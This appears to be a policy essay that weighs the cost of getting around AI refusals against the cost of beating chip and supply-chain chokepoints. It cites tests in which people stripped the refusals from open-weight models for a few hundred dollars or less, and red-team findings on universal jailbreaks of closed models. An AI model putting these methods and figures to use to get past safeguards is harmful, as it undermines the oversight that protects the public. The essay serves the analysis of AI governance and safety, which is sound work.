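# What it costs to get around AI refusals and physical supply chokepoints

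## What is being compared, and how is the cost of getting around a restraint measured?

A restraint on a dangerous project withholds something the project needs. This may be help from an AI model that its developers trained to decline certain requests, or a physical good or service that few suppliers can provide, such as an advanced chip, a rocket launch or a strand of synthetic DNA. Both kinds of restraint make a project harder or more expensive, but not impossible, and the size of the effect depends on who is attempting it.

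Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him break into a power company's computers, and the model declines, as it has been trained to do. This is a refusal. The man still has his laptop, and the model may well contain the knowledge he wanted. Now suppose a trading firm orders ten thousand advanced AI chips for a customer in a country under American export controls, and the manufacturer turns the order down. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) recounts how the Biden administration introduced such controls to limit Chinese access to leading AI. The firm does not have the chips, and rewording the order will not produce them.

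### Weights, refusals and chokepoints

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. The weights encode both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain questions about it, so anyone who has the weights can try to change that tendency.

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves. Under the definition in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the developer can see who is using the model and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, change and share, and nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by over 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, including one in which customers adapt a closed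 model through the developer's interface.

In addition to refusals, developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs, check accounts and watch for suspicious patterns of use. These extra safeguards run on the developer's servers, separately from the model, so a downloaded model does not include them.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, but malicious actors can also use the technique to undo a model's safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers would like open-weight models to resist this kind of alteration, a property they call tamper resistance. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed tamper resistance as a research goal and noted that it remains unclear how to rigorously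 estimate the worst a model might do after realistic tampering.

The physical counterpart is the chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls access. The clearest case is the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes it. For a chokepoint to work, the sellers or their governments must also be willing to refuse buyers, and a refused buyer must be unable to start making the good without great expense.

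### Four measures of cost

In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the idea of a work factor from physical security. It measures how well a barrier holds by comparing the cost of circumventing it with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. The password can be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but it is nearly worthless against a machine that tries a million a second, which would get through every value in less than half a second.

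They also saw a problem with the idea. Many mechanisms are defeated when someone finds a mistake in them rather than by systematic search, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Refusals in closed models have this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a cat-and-mouse game in which developers update models against each newly discovered weakness while attackers look for the next. A figure for the cost of getting past such a model is therefore a record of what particular people managed on a particular date, and it is less reliable than the construction budget of a factory.

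A price in dollars would in any case leave too much out. Circumvention cost has four parts:

- Money covers equipment, materials, wages and bribes.
- Time runs on the calendar, from the decision to start until the actor has the withheld thing in hand.
- Skill is the expertise that the route demands. It deserves its own entry because money does not always buy it: a group that no competent engineer would work for has a skill problem at any wage.
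- Visibility is the chance that someone in a position to object notices before the work is done.

*Schneider on Security*, a text on computer security, similarly grades attackers by funding, talent, time and organisational support, but adds that motivation or passion can substitute for funding.

Visibility is useful even though being seen doesn't stop anyone by itself. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get the papers, but he damages the cabinet, so the owner learns of the loss and can change plans. Similarly, if a state needs eight years to complete a factory and its rivals notice the work in the second year, they have six years to bargain, impose sanctions or prepare. Changing a file on a private computer leaves no comparable evidence for others to notice.

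The four parts combine differently when a route has several steps. Money adds up across all the steps, but time adds up only where one step must wait for another. The hardest step usually determines whether the actor has enough skill to complete the route. The risk of detection compounds, so three independent steps that each carry a 10 per cent chance of detection together carry a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

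### The cheapest route sets the cost

Most restraints leave several ways to get what they withhold, and an actor would not normally choose an expensive one. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, based a method on this. The analyst writes down the attacker's goal, the ways to reach it, and the steps each way requires. Each way costs the sum of its steps, and the goal costs as much as the cheapest way to reach it.

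Schneier uses a safe as an example, with invented figures. The cheapest way to open it without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until the bribe would have to be $60,000 higher, at $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, presumably because hiring thugs to threaten the same person is then cheaper than the bribe.

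There are three kinds of route around the restraints compared here: removing the restraint, bypassing it through purchase or theft, and building a replacement. Someone facing a closed model's refusal can try to get past the refusal, steal the weights, switch to an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or train a comparable model. Someone facing a refused chip order can try to get the ban lifted, obtain chips through false buyers, smuggling or rental, or set up independent supply, meaning the capacity to make chips without the firms that refused. The circumvention cost is the cost of the cheapest route for that actor.

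This has an awkward consequence for closed models. However well their safeguards hold, they can withhold only what the best open-weight model cannot do. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and by August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the lag at only several months. The other routes look forbidding by comparison. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. But an actor who can wait for the next free download needs neither a training budget nor a thief. (That holds only while open-weight developers keep catching up and keep publishing, which nobody is obliged to do.)

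The choice of route also depends on the actor. Schneier notes that someone worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, while someone worried about terrorists has to consider attackers who are ready to die. A government may be willing to pay ten times as much for a route that is twice as fast, or quieter. A group of five people may be unable to use any route that involves a construction site, which leaves them with only one.

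### Breaking once and breaking again

All of this concerns the cost of getting through once. Just as important is what the second person has to pay.

Biddle, England and colleagues considered this question for music and films in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They argue that when valuable things were physical objects, small-scale copying was usually uneconomic, and police and courts could stop large-scale copying. With digital goods, some fraction of users, possibly experts, will defeat any copy protection, and everyone else can then copy the result. A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker summarizes this as "break once, infringe anywhere". Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, describes the same pattern in attacks on computers, where one clever person works out an attack and then automates it in software, so that a whole class of systems fails together.

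After one person has altered an open-weight model and published the result, the next person needs only the altered file. The builders of a second factory, by contrast, can reuse drawings and lessons from the first, but they still have to pour concrete, buy machines and train staff.

If the first success costs F and each later one costs r, the total cost for N users who each need their own success is F + (N − 1) × r. The figures below are invented and illustrate only the pattern.

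| | First success (F) | Each later one (r) | Total for 1 user | Total for 10,000 users | Average per user at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model | $10,000 | $1 | $10,000 | about $20,000 | $2 |
| Factory | $10 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion | about $90 trillion | about $9 billion |

Going from one user to 10,000 cuts the average cost of the altered model by a factor of 5,000 and the average cost of the factory by a tenth.

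Ten thousand customers would not need to build 10,000 factories, because one could serve them all. If they shared its $10 billion cost equally, each would pay $1 million, plus the cost of making the chips. But 9,999 of them would then depend on whoever runs the factory, and that person could refuse to sell to them. The chokepoint would still exist under a new owner, perhaps a much less scrupulous one.

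On the software side, Biddle and colleagues restrict their argument to widely distributed goods and set aside military and industrial secrets, so it applies much better to open-weight models than to closed models, whose weights are closely guarded. Hosting sites can also take down an altered model, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Motivated users can still find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

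### What makes hardware governable

Differences of this kind explain why many proposals for governing AI target chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe computing hardware as a promising place to intervene because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. They rate hardware high on all four properties and also rate trained models, which allows a direct comparison with software.

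Hardware is detectable because training a leading model takes so much of it. By their calculation, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, and the buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields. Trained models are hard to detect because a copy on a disk looks like any other file, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, perhaps a few dozen chips.

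Excludability means that the holder of a good can keep others from using it. Whoever possesses a chip can unplug it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Trained models are rated medium, which seems to average two different situations. The developer of a closed model can exclude users as long as the weights stay secret, but permanently loses that power once the weights are published. Much the same is true of ideas. In the 1970s the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

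Hardware is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Trained models are hard to quantify, since nobody knows how many copies of a popular open-weight model exist.

Trained models, like hardware, rate high for concentrated supply, which is a less expected result. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, just as one firm, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on one other, ASML, for its EUV machines. But once a model's weights are released, anyone who downloads them can supply copies to others, whereas buying a chip does not enable the buyer to make more.

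These ratings describe a situation that could change. Sastry and colleagues concede that hardware would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread training across many small sites, and that some data centres may be hidden underground or inside other industrial buildings. Specialised models can also be dangerous without being large. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundredth of the computing power of models like GPT-4 to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises current policies for assuming that hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. The four properties are therefore best read as reasons to expect that a control could work, while whether a given control does work is an empirical question.

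This matters especially for proposals that humanity put off irreversible steps for a long time, for example until it has thought much harder about what future it wants (some philosophers call this a long reflection). A small annual risk of failure may be tolerable over five years but is serious over a century. If a restraint has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The consequences of failure also depend on the restraint. Once somebody publishes an altered model, even people who could never have altered it themselves can use it. After one state builds its own supply of chips, the next state must still pay most of the cost of building another, unless the first is willing to sell. The cost of getting around a restraint also changes over such a long period. Heim and colleagues point out that scientific progress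 keeps lowering the computing power needed for any given level of capability, so a chokepoint that withholds a great deal today may withhold much less in thirty years, even if no one builds a second factory.

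## What does it cost to remove refusals from a model anyone can download?

Removing refusals from many open-weight models takes an ordinary person a few minutes. In May 2026, journalists at the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The altered model then answered questions that the original had declined. The journalists did not report whether it had become worse at anything else, so removing refusals without making the model worse might take more time or effort.

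Larger models cost more to alter, though still very little. Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism and wrote *Guardrails Under Test*, gives one figure in CTC Sentinel (2026). For less than $200, on a single graphics card, someone cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters to about 1 per cent. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

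Removing most refusals from Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost less than $500 in computing. This figure comes from secondhand accounts of an independent safety evaluation. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary, one tester reduced refusals from 100 per cent to 5 per cent in about ten hours, and the model kept its core abilities. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety* repeats the cost and dates the evaluation to April 2026. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the tester's time would cost about $1,000, at least twice as much as the computing.

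| Model | Money | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (Financial Times test) | no specialist hardware | under 10 minutes | answered questions it had refused |
| A model with 70 billion parameters (CTC Sentinel) | under $200 | not given | refused about 1% of requests |
| Kimi K2.5 (independent evaluation) | under $500 of computing | about 10 hours of work | refusals fell from 100% to 5% |
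| Any model that someone has already altered | nothing | the length of a download | depends on who altered it |

The last row is the relevant one for most users, and the supply of altered models is growing fast. NPR, in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), reported that one large hosting site listed over 6,000 models altered by a single technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The developer of one removal program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

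The developer's figures are his own claims about his software. The two totals overlap, so adding them would double-count, and downloads can exceed users because one person can fetch the same file many times. Still, these problems don't easily explain a tenfold rise in listings in about two years, and the NPR figure leaves out models altered by other techniques.

Removing refusals used to take time and deep expertise, and amateurs have been able to do it only in recent months, with new tools, according to NPR. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security firm Alice, told NPR that it once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. His firm tests models for safety, so he has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, but the Financial Times test supports his account.

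Removing refusals takes a user from a model that refuses somewhat more than half of requests for help with terrorism to one that hardly ever refuses. Hadley's organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to such requests, with one attempt per request. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they warned the user but still supplied the content. Two of the 27 were altered versions that strangers had published, and those complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

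There is the least evidence about the largest models. According to Hadley, people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, and have done the same to a model with a trillion parameters, but he describes the process as uncertain at that scale. When Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, nobody outside the company could say how well its refusals would resist removal, and no other major laboratory that publishes weights had answered that question for its own models.

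### Why removal is cheap

The price is low because of the order in which developers train a model. They first train it on trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). They then train it to refuse certain requests, which changes its responses to those requests but has much less effect on its knowledge.

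A model trained to refuse is roughly like a library that owns some dangerous books and has a clerk with a list of titles he may not hand out. Anyone who gets past the clerk will find the books on the shelves. Jain and colleagues described something similar inside AI models in 2023. They found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" that makes a model's existing abilities look changed, and that a little further training brings the hidden ones back.

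Removing a model's refusals therefore costs much less than building the model. Developers spend most of a leading model's budget on its knowledge and skill. Anyone who alters the published file keeps all of that and has to undo only the refusal training, which came last.

People sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident, which is the best evidence that the refusals will not withstand a deliberate attempt to remove them. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own harmless documents can end up with a model that refuses less. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that harmless fine-tuning made a range of models more willing to comply with harmful requests, with very little loss of ability.

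### Hardened refusals

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Most continue the safety training in a special form, for example by simulating an attack on the model and training it to withstand that attack.

Researchers usually measure a safeguard by how many fine-tuning steps it survives. Each step shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly towards the desired answers. A few dozen steps can be enough to remove ordinary refusals. Designers of hardened versions often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best of these safeguards last only several hundred steps when other researchers try to break them. This gap can arise without bad faith, because designers test only the attacks they have thought of and attackers may use others.

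Hossain and colleagues built a common test to settle such disagreements. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, running up to 40 trials per kind to find the version that worked best. They scored the results from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Otherwise, an attack could count as a success even if it left the model too damaged to be useful.

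Every one of the 21 models failed. The worst score after tampering was above 0.74 in each case, and for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The average across malicious attacks on those models was nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not need to be clever about which attack he chose. (One of the models had little to lose. It scored 0.64 before anyone touched it.)

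Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of a single Llama model, released by the researchers who had designed the defences. The most successful lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model weakened this much, and customers would be unlikely to want it.

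Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three ordinary models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' ability to less than a quarter of its original level, but average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended figure on the two models that already had safety training. The seventh helped a little on one model and had no effect on the other two.

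The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. With careful adjustment, one of them reduced the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. This may help the hospital in the earlier example, which only wants to avoid damaging its model by accident, but it does little to stop someone who uses the stronger attack.

There is little reason to hope that size alone will solve the problem. In early tests of one kind of attack, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93, both higher than smaller models from the same families. But these tests covered only two models, both far smaller than the largest open-weight releases.

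### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model keeps dangerous knowledge after its refusals are removed, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out biology relevant to weapons, rather than changing the model's refusals.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program first searched each document for terms associated with the dangerous topics. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, or 8.4 per cent of the main training text. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI model, which could restore those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

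To test what the models had learned, the researchers asked about harmless biology that is closely related to the dangerous kind. A model could score 46 per cent on the original test without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest of the four answers. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their other abilities showed no measurable decline.

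The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as the hardened models used for comparison. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly wore down one well-regarded type of hardening, restored none of the missing biology.

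Filtering is a considerable advance, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing a model's refusals. The modified model would then respond to requests for help with a biological weapon, though with poor information on the subject. It would still have all the information that the developer did not filter out.

Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user supplies the relevant passage, so filtering is weakest where the information is easy to find, though the researchers point out that in such cases a person could read the passage without the model's help. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts and much less well for attitudes. Other groups who filtered out toxic text found that this sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. It is unclear how a developer would filter computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same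 knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, but this worked no better than leaving information out and often raised the models' scores on real biology.

OpenAI filtered the training text of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found the filtering ineffective. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was also the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. So most developers release models without publishing any estimate of what it would cost to remove the safeguards.

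### What 10,000 steps are worth

O'Brien and colleagues themselves doubt that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is enough. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment, code and expertise to run several thousand more, at very little extra cost.

The attacks in their own experiment took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or 34 chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $3 to $6 an hour (assumed figures), the total is about $100 to $200, or one to two cents a step. At that rate, a hardened refusal that lasts several hundred steps adds less than $20 to the cost. A model ten times larger would cost roughly ten times as much per step, though the number of steps might differ. Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic, and suggest that undoing thousands of steps of resistance may take only minutes and tens of dollars.

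Getting the text for fine-tuning may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker. The harmless biology collection used in the experiment and its test questions together cost over $200,000, according to their creators. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require help from experts. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than harmless material, since many of the people qualified to do it would refuse. But nobody knows how good the material has to be. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether data is a meaningful bottleneck.

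In an October 2026 preprint, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They argue that a model can lack all information about a subject and still learn it very quickly. They prove this with a model that consists of a single number, *a*. Its input *x* is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always *x*, and the model's answer is *a* × *x*. If *a* = 0, the model always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)², and the slope of that error at *a* = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, which makes the model's answer right every time.

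Real models are much more complicated, but the same thing could happen in them, because a model trained on a lot of permitted biology may easily learn the forbidden part, just as a good chemist can learn an unfamiliar reaction in an afternoon.

Rosati and colleagues also experimented on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They varied conditions unrelated to what a model knows and found that these strongly affected how fast it learned. After 293 steps in the original conditions, the filtered model answered 58.5 per cent of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9 per cent. In conditions that favoured the filtered model, it reached 69.3 per cent and the difference vanished. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its knowledge. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance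 once these conditions are taken into account.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. On questions that the models had not seen in training, which are a better test of real learning, the favourable conditions raised the filtered model's score from 45.3 to 54.0 per cent, still short of the unfiltered model's 60.0. Each average comes from only three runs, and scores vary by several points between runs, so the remaining difference could be real or noise. The experiment also stopped at 293 steps, far short of 10,000. It establishes only that a model's lack of knowledge is not enough to infer that an attacker will need many steps. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still be useful.

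These results suggest that an attacker would face the following additional costs. The computing costs are for a model with about 7 billion parameters, at the rental prices assumed above.

| Safeguard | Extra computing | Other extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals hardened by special training | under $20 | a few more trials |
| Dangerous text left out of training | $100 to $200, perhaps much less if Rosati and colleagues are right | possibly tens of thousands of dollars for material, plus expert help |

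Even if breaking the safeguard costs the larger sum, only the first person to do it has to pay. If that person spends $50,000 and publishes the result, and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $50 per user.

People remove refusals for many reasons. Some want pornography, and the developer of the removal program told NPR that he objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. Hobbyists like him do the work for free, and a terrorist can then use the same file. Far fewer hobbyists have any reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars teaching a model about biological weapons and then publish it. This may be the strongest argument for filtering, because a would-be attacker can't rely on free work by people who mean no harm. He has to pay for the training himself or find someone who shares his aims.

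### What remains to be paid after removal

An altered model still needs hardware to run on. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap laptop, and one with 70 billion would need 35 gigabytes, which requires a powerful workstation.

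Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18 Nvidia H100s, a common chip for this work with 80 gigabytes of memory. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the chips would cost $540,000, not counting the surrounding machines, electricity or cooling. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost $54 an hour, so ten hours' rent would exceed the entire computing bill for removing Kimi K2.5's refusals. Someone who can tolerate very slow answers could use cheaper equipment.

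The $400 laptop runs a small model with correspondingly limited abilities, not the leading open-weight model. Even the largest open-weight models trail the best closed ones, at least in offensive hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

Removing refusals can also make a model less capable, though a careful attacker seems able to keep this loss small. Hossain and colleagues removed refusals with a loss of a tenth or less in every model they tested, and Kimi K2.5 reportedly kept its core abilities. But when Hossain and colleagues made one model as compliant as possible, ignoring everything else, its score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Hadley warns that models stripped of refusals can behave quite differently from the originals, and a user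 with no expertise in the subject may not notice that the answers have got worse.

People who cannot afford the hardware, or don't want the trouble, can now pay companies for access to altered models that run on the companies' own machines. These customers are somewhat more visible than someone running a private copy on their own hardware, because they have to deal with a seller, as does anyone who rents 18 chips from a data centre. Whether that leads to detection depends on what the seller records and is willing to report, and a company that advertises models that never refuse may not be eager to record or report much. Hadley wants legal obligations to cover the firms that run open-weight models for others, as well as the developers who publish them.

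## What does it cost to get past the refusals of a model kept on its developer's servers?

In recent public tests, experts took six or seven hours to get a well-defended closed model to answer forbidden requests. The weakest closed models took minutes, or less than $60 of automated attempts. One tester reportedly spent ten hours on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so the first break takes roughly the same effort for both kinds of model. But a developer who learns of a break in a closed model can repair it, while nobody can repair the altered copies of an open-weight model.

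### The layers around a closed model

The man who wants to break into a power company's computers would face a closed model's safeguards one after another. The developer may ask who he is before giving him an account. A filter can block his request before it reaches the model, and a second filter can block any answer before he sees it. The developer may also close his account if it notices that he asked something similar last week.

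A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new technique for each one.

A hypothetical example shows why the layers work better together. If three layers each independently stop 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real layers are not independent, since a request that misleads the model may well mislead the filter too. In the example, banning the user after 20 attempts reduces the chance of success to 2 per cent. Bans therefore matter a great deal, though how much depends on how hard it is to open another account.

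Developers have begun to restrict who can have an account with access to the most dangerous abilities. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* puts the number of organisations approved to use the most cyber-capable American models at a few hundred. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive hacking and biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for defenders it trusts. A jailbreak doesn't help a member of the public if the version he can use doesn't give access to the abilities he wants.

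### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best evidence on the effort required comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers, with the developers' cooperation. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that they found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

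Getting past refusals has become harder, at least in some cases. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's refusals and over 7 hours to get past the later one's, about 40 times as long. At the illustrative wage of $100 an hour used above, the cost rose from about $17 to just over $700.

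The two figures measure somewhat different things, which weakens the comparison. The 10 minutes went on finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the 7 hours went on inventing a new attack. Part of the improvement is still real, since the later model evidently resisted publicly known attacks. But if somebody published the seven-hour attack and the developer did nothing, the next person might need only minutes.

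The comparison also covers just two models, in one of the most heavily defended categories of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (the staff who attack systems to test them), the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. AISI also found models that answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer can add a monitoring model that looks for dangerous biology, but this does nothing about fraud or hacking, where monitoring would inconvenience more innocent users.

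Specialists spent these hours, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The hours also do not measure how much harm would follow, because AISI recorded whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct or whether a novice could use it.

In spring 2026 AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this time against hacking requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited material for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same figure. If jailbreaks for categories outside biology used to take ten minutes,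 six hours for hacking suggests that OpenAI has extended serious protection to a second category, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and requests were different.

The hours may not keep rising, for two reasons. First, in February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers with a similar tool could replace much of the expert's time with computing. Second, a universal jailbreak has also gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

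To prevent this, OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. The developer is at a disadvantage because it has to find every weakness that matters, while an attacker needs only one.

### The weakest closed model sets the price

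An attacker who gives up on one closed model can try another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested how much this helps in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

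FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of the models for less than $300 each. Jailbreaking the weaker one cost $58 across all domains tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, over 200 times the $58 figure. That estimate applies only to the method FAR.AI used. As the AI Frontiers article shows, a model that resists one set of tools can still be jailbroken with a different method.

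FAR.AI's dollar figures are for an attacker who makes little effort of his own. They exclude the skill that went into building the toolkit, so they are too low for someone starting from nothing. An expert who learned from each attempt would do better than the toolkit alone. FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten on some models.

| Closed model tested | Type of request | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
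|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models (AISI) | biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time, using a known weakness |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards (AISI) | biological misuse | over 7 hours of expert time |
| GPT-5.5 (AISI test, reported by The Decoder) | hacking | 6 hours |
| Weakest of four models, July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | all domains tested | $58 |
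| Two strongest of the four (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | all domains tested | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |

AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard it is to break, using data from a public competition in which people attacked a range of models. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Robustness seems to depend on how much work the developer puts into its defences. FAR.AI agrees, and adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defence. Weak safeguards are therefore mostly a developer's choice, and developers who invest in strong ones cannot make their competitors do the same. An attacker who finds a poorly defended model good enough for their purpose doesn't need to pay the $14,000 it costs to break a rival model.

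### A break that the developer can withdraw

After AISI reported its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards several times, though AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Still, OpenAI was able to change the model for all its users, and it says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this option, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out.

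An attacker has to keep paying for access, because the developer closes jailbreaks. If each jailbreak costs *c* to find and works for *L* days, then access for *T* days costs about *c* × *T* / *L*. If the seven-hour, $700 attack worked for two weeks each time, a figure chosen only for illustration, a year of access would take 26 jailbreaks and 182 hours of expert work, and would cost $18,200. Over the same year, someone who had already altered an open-weight model would pay only for the computing to run it.

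By this formula, halving the lifetime of a jailbreak raises the attacker's cost as much as doubling the effort needed to find it. A developer with mediocre defences that repairs them within a day could be safer than one with excellent defences that takes six months. This assumes that the developer notices the jailbreak and that each new one is as hard to find as the last. An attacker who keeps his method secret may be able to use it for much longer than two weeks.

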